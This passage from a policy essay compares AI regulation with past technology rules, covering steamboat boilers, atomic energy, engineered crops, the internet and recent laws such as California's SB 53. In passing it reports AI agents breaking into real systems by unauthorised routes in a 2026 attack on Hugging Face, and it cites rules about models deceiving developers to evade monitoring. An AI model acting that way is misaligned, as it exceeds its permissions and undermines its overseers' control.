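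Narayanan expects AI to change the world at roughly the same pace as earlier technologies. He thinks laboratories may soon achieve some form of recursive self-improvement, but that it could amount to a machine trying out many small changes and keeping the ones that work. That would change little in hospitals, schools and most firms. So far the figures for firms fit his view. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

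The loop could still do harm. Skill at software includes skill at breaking into other people's software, and a company far ahead in that alone could have a lot of power. A speedup in software might also spread to other kinds of work, for instance if automated researchers found a way for AI to learn new jobs from a few examples.

### Resilience or a slower pace

The best response depends on which of these outcomes people expect. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit damage from harms that nobody can predict in detail. Governments could fund research on risks, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI to find weaknesses in their own software. Most of these measures would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be a normal technology.

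They reject "nonproliferation", which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations through licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights. They argue that too many people already know how to build capable models, and that falling costs would force governments to use ever harsher methods to enforce the restrictions. If thousands of products depended on two or three permitted models, one flaw could affect them all. A few companies would also gain a great deal of power.

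They admit that their advice could do harm if they are wrong. Widely available models make it easier for many people to defend themselves, but would also make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. This approach suits a technology that spreads over decades much better than a self-sustaining acceleration, because governments might have only months to notice the acceleration, agree on what was happening and act.

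The AI Futures Project wants to remove that time pressure. Rodriguez and Cox describe its proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Under the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment and on sharing power widely. One of the people behind the plan told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year.

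The case for this plan rests on automated research, not just on AI's importance. Electricity was important too, but an international agreement in 1890 to delay it by ten years would mostly have left people without electric light for longer. People had no fear that power stations would begin designing much better ones within months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI that can fully build its own successors might increase the risk that people lose control, and would make it much more important to secure and monitor each system. A mistake that one model passed on to the next could spread through several generations before anyone found it.

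Some of the people closest to this research also want to control its speed. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved. Clark writes in his newsletter that the employees are asking the United States to help them pace AI progress. A company that slows down alone may just fall behind the others, which gives worried employees a reason to want a government to slow all of them down.

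Any such agreement would need a way to tell when AI research was starting to sustain its own acceleration, and outsiders can't do that yet. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would most like AI companies to publish: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is split between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Both sides have a reason to support this. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but in their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team they agreed that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for them.

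## On what grounds have governments given a technology its own rules?

Brian Williamson, a telecoms consultant, wrote in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, that "steam, electricity, and computing were not regulated (though some applications were)". If he is right, a treaty to slow down AI research would break with precedent. Williamson wants governments to treat AI as they treated those technologies. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, he thinks they may need a surveillance law, which should apply whether or not the surveillance uses AI.

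The words in brackets allow a great deal of regulation, since almost any rule about steam concerns some application of it. It is more useful to ask how narrow a technology's rules were, what reason lawmakers gave for them, and what happened afterwards.

### Steam boilers on American rivers

Early American steamboats often blew up. By one estimate, explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe how Congress reacted to one disaster at a time. After an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, Congress took up a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers but soon dropped it. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830, Congress still passed no safety law, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific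 society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water inside turned into explosive hydrogen.

In April 1838 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati. By July the U.S. Congress had passed a law to protect passengers, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It required steamboats to get a new licence to carry goods or passengers, and owners to have the boilers inspected every six months. Someone suing over an accident normally has to prove negligence, but under the Act a burst boiler counted as proof unless the owner could show otherwise. A crew member whose carelessness killed someone was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years of hard labour.

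Langlois and colleagues found that the Act had no measurable effect on explosions. Inspectors had no standard to apply, and their only income from the work was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection, so they had little reason to fail a boiler. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

The U.S. Congress tried again in August 1852. In the previous eight months, according to the reference article *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions had killed more than 700 people. The new rules applied only to passenger steamers and were much more precise. Once a year an inspector filled each boiler with cold water and raised the pressure well above its working pressure. A standard new high-pressure boiler with a working limit of 110 pounds per square inch was tested at 165. A weak boiler full of cold water splits or leaks instead of exploding, as it would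 if full of steam. Inspectors could also put a safety valve out of the crew's reach. The government now paid the inspectors, who licensed engineers and pilots as well.

Explosions then became much rarer. Langlois and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the Act by extending the earlier trend on the western rivers. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile travelled averaged a little over a third of the projected number. But the rate had already fallen by about four fifths between the late 1820s and the late 1840s, as builders and crews slowly improved their equipment and methods. One of the most important improvements, a pump that kept the boilers supplied with water while the boat was docked, became common only just before 1852, so it may account for some of the fall after the Act.

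This case fits Williamson's claim in one way. Congress never regulated steam power as a whole, and neither Act covered factory boilers. But he thinks rules should be neutral between technologies, and these rules were not. The special manslaughter rule, for example, applied to steamboat crews but not to the crews of sailing ships.

### The boilers that Britain left alone

Britain had safety laws for passenger steamships and trains by the early 1850s, but not for the boilers that drove its factories. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* counts 486 deaths from boiler explosions in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Between 1863 and 1868, boilers killed 390 people, while railway accidents killed 244 passengers. Some users put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had been in sole charge of boilers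 beneath four storeys of workers.

Existing law did little to prevent this. Coroners' juries, which rarely included anyone who understood boilers, almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. An injured worker had little chance of winning damages without proof that the employer was personally negligent. Yet Parliament did not make inspection compulsory. Bills that would have done so failed in 1869 and 1870, and an Act of 1882 only allowed the government to hold an inquiry after a boiler had exploded.

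Bartrip's explanation is mainly political. In 1855 steam users in Manchester set up a private inspection association, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection", and insurance companies soon offered inspections too. These organisations opposed the bills. The MP who chaired the parliamentary committee on boiler explosions also sat on the Manchester association's committee. Trade unions took little interest until the mid-1870s, and two government departments each insisted that boilers were the other's responsibility. Private inspectors had good safety records, but in 1870 they covered fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 boilers.

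The difference between the two countries may also have had a practical reason. An American steamboat already needed papers from a customs officer, so Congress could make a boiler certificate a condition of getting them. Britain had no register of factory boilers, so an inspector would have had to find them first.

### Atomic energy

Governments regulated atomic energy without waiting for accidents. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, passed a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country (plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release large amounts of energy through a nuclear chain reaction). Private citizens could not own a plant that made such material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb.

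The Act also applied to knowledge. All data about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power became "restricted data" unless the Commission decided publication was safe. The definition had no exception for private scientists who made a discovery by themselves. Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

Congress gave two reasons for treating atomic energy separately. The first was that it expected atomic energy to "cause profound changes in our present way of life", and it admitted that nobody could yet tell what the civilian effects would be. This resembles the argument from large impacts. The second was "the common defense and security", which Congress called the paramount objective.

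The harshest rules followed from the concern about security. They were much looser for quantities too small for a bomb, and hospitals could get material for treating patients. The expectation of profound change led to a milder requirement. Before the Commission could license a new commercial use, it had to send the President a report estimating the social, political, economic and international effects, and Congress then had 90 days to consider the report. The report required the kind of prediction that Collingridge later called hopeless.

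Strict control was workable because a bomb needs a rare material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a State Department committee in 1946, explained that a chain reaction is impossible without uranium. Thorium can help to make an explosive, but only if there is a fairly large amount of uranium to start with. A government that controlled every source of uranium could therefore prevent others from making a bomb even if they knew how. The committee wanted an international authority to own or lease all the world's useful deposits of both metals. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan, so each country kept control of its own material.

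The controls on information were less successful. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in 1953. According to the reference article *Atomic Energy Acts*, extreme secrecy made little sense once the United States had lost its monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies run reactors with a licence. The government still owned the fuel, but Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The U.S. Code's *Purpose of chapter* still provides for government control of nuclear material, "whether owned by the Government or others".

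Atomic energy isn't a general-purpose technology, so it doesn't contradict what Williamson wrote. But governments didn't wait for specific harms before making rules for it, so his examples don't show that they always wait.

### Genetic engineering

Genetic engineering had harmed nobody when scientists first restricted it. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them.

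They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and researchers would put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines and made following them a condition of its grants. The grants gave the government some control even without a rare material like uranium to restrict, but the guidelines didn't bind companies that spent their own money. After years without an accident, the institutes relaxed the guidelines.

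Once companies wanted to sell engineered plants, governments had to choose between two kinds of rule. A *product-based* rule depends on the plant's traits, such as whether it is poisonous or likely to become a weed. A *process-based* rule depends on how it was made.

The United States mostly regulated genetically engineered products by what they were, not by how they were made. In a 1986 policy, the White House concluded that the government could generally rely on existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. In 1990 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, based its rules on the use of genetic engineering itself. Anyone who altered an organism's genes in a way that does not happen naturally needed a case-by-case risk assessment and approval before releasing it.

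The American rules have always depended on how a plant was made as well as on the product itself. The Department of Agriculture reviewed engineered plants if they contained DNA from a plant pest. Many did, because a bacterium that infects plants was a common tool for inserting genes. In 2016 the department decided that a mushroom edited to resist browning needed no review because it contained no such DNA. In 2020 it exempted some plants with changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced. A federal court in California struck down the new rules in December 2024, and the department went back to the old ones.

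The European rules had odder results. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, then kept the plants that turned out well. EU law exempted these plants from its rules on genetically modified organisms, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption did not cover newer methods such as gene editing. A plant with many random mutations could therefore go on sale like any other crop, while a plant with one deliberate change needed full approval, even if the same change could have arisen by chance.

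The EU has now changed this for many gene-edited plants. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) records the final vote, on 17 June 2026, for a new regulation. According to the Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026), the regulation focuses on the final plant's genetic characteristics. Plants go into category 1 if their genetic changes are limited and could also have come from conventional breeding. Once this is verified, the law treats them much like ordinary crops. Other gene-edited plants go into category 2 and face stricter rules. *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, from the biotechnology group ISAAA, adds that countries may ban the growing of category 2 plants. The rules should apply from 2028.

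The way a plant is made still matters, though. Breeders have to prove that a plant belongs in category 1 only for plants made with one of the new techniques, and organic farmers may not use these plants at all. Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of the change, calls it the deregulation of the vast majority of new GMOs, which remain GMOs under the law's own definition.

One advantage of process-based rules is that a developer knows at once whether a plant comes from gene editing, while finding out whether it will spread as a weed may take years. When people know little about a technology, as at Asilomar, how a product was made may be the best available guide to its danger. That guide becomes less useful as they learn which products are dangerous.

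### The internet

The United States gave the internet special rules early on, although the internet is usually the main example of governments leaving a new technology alone. The most important of these rules was more lenient than the ordinary law.

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory message a user had posted. One reason was that Prodigy removed some offensive messages, which made it look like a publisher. A service that removed nothing seemed safer from lawsuits. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, under which a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post and can remove posts without losing this protection. Its stated aims included keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". A newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints, but not for the same words in a reader's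 comment on its website.

Congress was stricter elsewhere in the same law, making it a crime to send indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down most of that part in 1997 because it would have suppressed too much lawful speech between adults.

Williamson would presumably object to a ban that applied only online. But his principle that rules should not depend on the technology also counts against Section 230. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, praises a similar decision to exempt internet services from the rules for telephone companies. It argues that the EU made the opposite choice for broadband and discouraged investment in new networks. On this view, the EU treated a new technology too much like an old one.

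Governments added stricter rules when particular harms became visible, which fits Williamson's account. In 1998 Congress limited what websites could collect from children under 13, and in 2018 it removed part of Section 230's protection in sex trafficking cases. The EU's general data protection law, which took effect in 2018, covers many paper files as well as websites, so it is close to the neutral law he recommends. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 puts the heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to keep out children under 16.

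The delay allowed Facebook to become entrenched, which is the problem Collingridge described. By 2018 it already had about two billion users, and many businesses and families had come to rely on it.

### Which grounds predict the rules?

Five possible grounds for special rules come up in these histories: how severe the harm is, how quickly it happens, whether there is an input governments can control, whether existing liability law works, and how frightened the public is. The table's entries for public fear are rough judgements.

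| Case | Severity | Speed | Controllable input | Liability law | Public fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboats | Over 100 deaths at once | Instant | Boilers on boats that already needed papers | Too weak | High | Inspection |
| British factory boilers | Up to about 30 deaths at once | Instant | Boilers, but with no register | Too weak | Moderate | Inquiries after explosions |
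| Atomic energy | Whole cities | Instant | Uranium | Irrelevant | High | State ownership and secrecy |
| Engineered plants in the US | Uncertain | Probably slow | None | Mostly untested | Low | Mainly existing laws |
| Engineered plants in the EU | Uncertain | Probably slow | None | Mostly untested | High | Approval before release |
| The internet in the 1990s | Mostly small harms to many people | Slow | None | Too strict, according to Congress | Moderate | Some lighter rules |

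The table leaves out economic importance because it predicts little about the rules a technology gets. Steam power changed the whole economy, and American lawmakers responded with rules for steamboats. Atomic energy has had much smaller economic effects but got the strictest rules of all. If governments had followed the argument from large impacts, steam power would have had the stricter rules.

Severity is a better explanation. Bourgon pointed out that governments treat nuclear weapons very differently from the internet. The obvious reason is that a nuclear weapon can destroy a city. But severity can't explain why the United States and Europe had such different rules for the same genetically engineered plants. It explains the two boiler cases only if lawmakers care more about the worst single disaster than about total deaths. American steamboat explosions killed about 100 people a year on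 average, and British boilers killed about 70 a year in the 1860s, but no British factory explosion killed nearly as many people as the explosion of the steamboat *Moselle*.

How suddenly a technology does harm helps to explain what kind of rule a government chooses. Once a boiler has burst, it is too late to correct the mistake, so it makes sense to test boilers beforehand. Most of the internet's harms built up slowly enough for governments to act later. Britain's factory boilers are an exception, because they also killed suddenly but Parliament relied on inquiries afterwards.

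A controllable input affects whether strict rules can work, but it isn't itself a reason for a government to regulate. Uranium is the clearest example. The American rules on atomic secrets were about as strict as the rules on nuclear material, but once another country had the knowledge, the United States could not use its laws to take that knowledge away.

Failures of liability law are a poor guide to whether a government will give a technology its own rules. The courts gave victims of boiler explosions little help in either country, yet only the United States introduced compulsory inspection for the boats in question. In the internet case, Congress thought the law was too hard on companies and relaxed it. So even when existing law clearly doesn't fit a new technology, we can't tell from that alone whether the special rules should be stricter or looser. Bartrip thinks, however, that the common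 law's failures created pressure for safety inspection in British factories, mines and railways. Such failures may make new rules more likely without being enough to bring them about.

Public fear is most useful for predicting when governments will act. Congress passed its first steamboat law less than three months after the *Moselle* disaster, even though steamboat travel had been getting safer per mile. Langlois and colleagues calculate that the risk of dying in a boiler explosion was of the same order as the risk of dying in a car during most of the twentieth century. Fear also helps to explain why Europe became so strict about engineered crops. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef, and Europeans were suspicious of official assurances about food when the first shipments of engineered soybeans arrived later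 that year. But the beef scare can't explain why Europe had already chosen process-based rules in 1990.

Organised interests seem to matter as much as any of the five grounds in the table. In the debate before the 1852 Act, steamboat owners in the West wanted a new inspection system, partly because the government would pay for it. In Britain, private inspectors and insurers had their own reasons to keep the government out.

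With six cases and five grounds, a pattern could easily be a coincidence. A ground can also predict laws without justifying them. For example, the number of people killed in one accident may predict when lawmakers will act, but it doesn't justify ignoring a larger number who die one at a time.

### Were some special rules mistakes?

The usual example of a bad special rule is Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on the road, carrying a red flag. Parliament made the flag optional in 1878, but drivers could not go much faster than a walking pace until 1896. AEI's article objects that the law denied people the benefit of faster travel, that it dealt with a danger that was greater with horses than with engines, and that pedestrians who had only seen slow vehicles didn't know how to avoid fast ones when the law changed.

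The loss of speed is a good objection. The claim about pedestrians is plausible, but AEI gives no figures for it. AEI also objects that an engine is less likely than a horse to escape its driver's control, but this overlooks part of the rule's purpose. The Act, which the article quotes, required the person with the flag to warn riders and help horses past. Lawmakers were worried about what a heavy steam engine would do to other people's horses, which was reasonable in 1865, when there were no petrol cars. The bigger mistake was to keep applying the rule to lighter and quieter vehicles 30 years later.

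Electricity had a similar law, which also counts against Williamson's claim that electricity was not regulated. Under Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882, a company generally needed official permission to lay cables under the streets, and after 21 years the local authority could buy the whole system for the value of its equipment alone. Lawmakers wanted to prevent private monopolies like those in gas and water. Investors were unwilling to build systems they might lose so soon, and in 1888 Parliament doubled the period to 42 years. Historians still disagree about how much the law delayed electric lighting, since Britain also had plenty of cheap gas.

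Williamson objects more generally that special rules can keep out the safer option. Suppose that doctors make a serious mistake in 5 of every 100 prescriptions and an AI system does so in 3 of every 100 (both figures are invented). A law that lets only doctors prescribe then causes two extra serious mistakes per 100 prescriptions. This argument is strong when people know both error rates. It is weaker if the AI system is new and nobody has measured its errors, or if one flaw in it could affect every patient at once, while different doctors make different mistakes.

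Sensible rules can also include bad details. Under the 1852 steamboat law, the Treasury introduced a device called the Evans patent safety guard. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) treats this as a failure, even though the inspection system as a whole probably saved lives.

Governments can also err by doing too little. The 1838 steamboat law had penalties and inspectors but no test that a bad boiler would fail, and Congress took 14 years to correct this. Britain's decision not to inspect factory boilers is harder to judge. Deaths fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year between 1881 and 1885, while the number of boilers grew. Bartrip suggests several reasons, including stronger steel, private inspection and better-trained workers. A critic of regulation could fairly say that boilers became safer without compulsory inspection. But hundreds of people died in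 the meantime, and the American experience suggests that a simple yearly pressure test would have saved some of them.

Lawmakers can reduce both risks by planning to change the rules. Congress wrote in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that any law on such an uncertain subject would need revision from time to time, and it revised the Act thoroughly within eight years. European lawmakers first adopted their process-based rules for engineered organisms in 1990 and took until 2026 to agree that a gene-edited plant could be treated much like an ordinary one.

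## Do AI laws single out AI or something narrower?

Lawmakers who want rules for AI can target the technology itself, what people do with it, or something a regulator can measure, such as the computing power used to build a system. The choice is much like the one between product-based and process-based rules for engineered plants. Lawyers argued about the same question when the internet was new, in a debate that began with a comparison of internet law to a "law of the horse".

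### The law of the horse

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that he doubted the subject deserved its own course. Courts had decided many cases about the sale of horses, people kicked by horses and vets who treated horses, but he argued that a course on "the law of the horse" would be shallow because the cases had little in common except the animal. He thought students would learn more from studying contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), which apply to horses and much else. He added that lawmakers often make mistakes, especially when a technology is changing fast.

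Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, answered in 1999 that the internet could teach lawyers something general. Law constrains people, but so do social norms, prices and the way their surroundings are built. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but a website in the 1990s couldn't detect this because of how programmers had designed the network. Programmers can change such a design, and governments can press them to. Lessig suggested that a browser could signal that its user was a child, and that the law could require websites to respond. His argument supports studying the internet more than it supports giving the internet its own statute. It still matters for AI because rules can also govern how developers build a system, for example what an agent can access.

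In 2015, Ryan Calo, who studies robots and the law, proposed that a technology is exceptional if its arrival in ordinary life requires systematic change to the law or legal institutions, either to preserve the existing balance of values or to replace it deliberately. Amending a single statute would not meet this test. Calo thought robots might meet it because they combine three qualities: they act on the physical world, they do useful things that their makers did not foresee, and people respond to them as if they were alive.

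Jack Balkin, another law professor, replied that it was a mistake to look for a technology's essential qualities apart from how people use it, because uses change. A language model that helps with homework raises questions about education, while the same model with access to a bank account raises questions about who has to pay for what it buys. This is a good reason not to write a single law to cover every use of AI. But Calo's point about unforeseen behaviour was supported in 2026, when agents broke into real systems by routes that nobody had chosen. Balkin could answer that they did so only because people had given them tools and a long task.

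Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, argued in 2013 that "technology" is a poor target for regulation. If a harm matters when a machine causes it, it usually matters when a person causes it by hand, so a rule aimed only at the machine misses cases it should cover. She thought lawmakers should ask which laws no longer work because of a technical change. In earlier work she had listed four possibilities: new conduct may need its own rule, people may not know how an old rule applies, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or it may be obsolete. On this approach, a new technology is a reason to review the law, but the resulting rule need not mention the technology.

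### What neutral wording costs

A technology-neutral law can apply to inventions its drafters never imagined. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), cites the American law on equal access to credit, which dates from 1974 and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator interpreted this requirement as ruling out AI models so opaque that the lender could not give specific reasons, and Congress didn't have to pass a law about AI for it to do so.

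General words can be vague, though. From 1995 to 1998, Montana had no fixed daytime speed limit for cars and told drivers only to be reasonable and prudent. The state's highest court struck the rule down because drivers could not tell what it required. A limit of 75 miles an hour is clear, even if it ignores the weather and the driver's skill.

A law can also depend on assumptions about a technology without naming it. Congress drafted the Copyright Act of 1976 to apply to any medium, but did not foresee how people would use home video recorders, let alone streaming. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that people could record television programmes to watch later.

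A broadly worded law can become dangerous as the technology it covers spreads. In the 1980s, when few people had computers, Congress made it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Once almost everyone had a computer, a prosecutor could argue that an employee who checked personal email at work had committed a crime. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, in the case of a policeman who had searched a number-plate database for private reasons. The majority observed that the government's interpretation would also cover people who exaggerated on dating websites.

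Dickinson tells this story as a warning against laws aimed at one technology, but most of the trouble came from the breadth of the words "exceeds authorized access". The general standards he prefers are broad too, though the common law (the rules judges develop case by case) has the advantage that courts have spent centuries working out what its broad words mean.

### Dickinson's case for doing less

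Dickinson thinks new technology rarely needs new law. He says people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it, and he finds this pattern with the printing press, comic books and video games as well as AI.

One of Dickinson's objections, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that lawmakers can't know enough. Hayek argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that much of it can't be written down. To regulate self-driving cars well, a legislature would need to understand local roads and how much risk each person would accept for a quicker journey, as well as the sensors and software. Dickinson adds that after at least a century of interest, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people.

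This counts heavily against a law that tries to find the best balance of costs and benefits, but less against one that tries to prevent one serious failure. When Congress required pressure tests for steamboat boilers in 1852, it didn't need to know how much passengers valued a faster trip.

Dickinson also worries about capture, which happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In 2018 California hurriedly passed a privacy law to head off a stricter proposal that voters were likely to approve. Legislators used some wording from lobbyists, and large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. He accepts that the law gave users real new rights. He thinks AI is especially prone to capture because regulators depend on the companies to explain what the technology does.

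His third worry is ossification, the tendency of rules to become too hard to change. American agencies spend years preparing a rule to withstand the lawsuits that will follow, and the product may have changed by the time the rule is ready. Europe's 36 years with its process-based rules for engineered organisms suggest that legislatures have the same problem.

Dickinson believes courts can cope with AI with the tools they already have. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another car, and no engineer can say which part of the system was at fault. A court could leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance. It could make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. Or it could presume the manufacturer was careless unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. An English court applied this kind of presumption to a flour dealer in 1863, after a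 barrel fell from his window onto a passer-by.

He also describes legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal that an AI system should count as acting reasonably if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and machines doing the same task. Suppose people do 90 per cent of the driving and cause 5 accidents per million miles, while AI systems do the rest and cause 2. The average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, so a system that causes 3 acts reasonably. If AI systems later do 90 per cent of the driving, the average falls to 2.3, and a system that causes 3 no longer does. The standard becomes stricter as the technology improves, without new legislation.

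Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026) takes a more moderate view. He complains that legal scholars sometimes attribute the abilities of imagined future systems to existing ones. He warns that relying too much on the idea that AI is exceptional can let people blame the machine for decisions they remain responsible for, and can lead lawmakers to overlook the compromises built into existing law. But he thinks a milder form of the idea is useful for finding gaps in the law. He favours adding a few cheap requirements, such as good documentation and clear responsibility, to existing laws.

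Herbosch's first danger is real, but treating AI as exceptional doesn't have to excuse anyone. If a company knows that its agents may carry out tasks in ways it never authorised, that is a reason to hold the company responsible for what they do.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

Dickinson's general rule is that people may innovate until they demonstrably cause harm, and the law should respond afterwards. This works when the harm is limited and the person responsible can pay for it. It works badly when the harm is more than the company can pay for, and it fails when the harm is irreversible, because compensation can't undo it.

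Suppose a company has assets of $200 million, and its product has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million. But the company can lose no more than $200 million, so its expected loss is only $2 million. It has no financial reason to spend $5 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, although the precaution would save society $10 million in expected damage. In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell gave inability to pay as one of his main reasons for regulating in advance. Another was that victims may never sue, for example because they can't tell who harmed them.

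Dickinson could reply that courts can sometimes order people to stop before any harm occurs. But a court usually wants evidence that a particular harm is likely, which is hard to provide for a disaster that has never happened. Compulsory insurance is another possible answer, since insurers would charge more for riskier products, but they may not cover all of the possible damage. When the United States wanted private nuclear power stations in the 1950s, insurers would cover only a small part of it, so in 1957 Congress capped what the industry would have to pay and committed public money to cover most of the rest.

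This is a strong argument for some rules in advance, and it adds a legal reason to the economic one for waiting when a decision is irreversible. But it applies equally to dams and to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, so it supports rules for a kind of harm rather than for AI as such. It also doesn't apply to most of what Dickinson covers, such as a program that wrongly refuses someone a loan, because courts can recognise that harm and a bank can pay for it.

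### What current AI laws look for

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines AI broadly, but most of the duties it imposes depend on how a system is used. Its definition, as quoted by Herbosch, covers "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and the system must also infer its outputs from the input it receives. The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. It puts strict requirements on "high-risk" uses, which include choosing whom to hire, judging who can repay a loan, and use in certain products that already need safety approval.

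The Act treats general-purpose models separately because a company that trains one can't know everything that people will use it for. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to fall into this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

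California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is narrower. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers a "frontier model", defined as a "foundation model" trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning by the developer. That threshold is ten times the European figure. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks.

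Every developer of a frontier model has to publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. "Large" developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They have to send the state a summary of any risks they find in their internal use of the models, normally every three months.

New York and Illinois have since adopted the same two numbers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version counted a developer as large if it had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment replaced that spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a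 first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law whose main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under an earlier text of the bill, payment to the auditor can't depend on the result (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has some reason to be lenient, as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 did.

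Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. The states agree closely on whom to regulate but less on what to require. Their laws may not last in this form, because the federal government opposes them. Herbosch notes that in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The President then ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court.

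None of the three states defines danger by compute. In California, a "catastrophic risk" is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The last two are close to the criterion that a system can act by means its operators did not authorise.

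The casualty threshold keeps the definition narrow, perhaps too narrow for an early warning. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. California also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found little sign that the agents tried to deceive people. So OpenAI might not have had to report the attack under these definitions, although it was one of the clearest signs so far of the behaviour the law is about.

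### Three systems and the rules that apply to them

Three imaginary systems show how differently the triggers work.

The first is a small program that looks at photographs of moles and estimates whether they are cancerous. Training it takes about 10¹⁷ operations, a billionth of California's threshold, and it can do nothing else. It doesn't count as a frontier model anywhere, but a mistake could kill a patient. In Europe it needs approval as a medical device, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 also classifies AI products as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to approve them.

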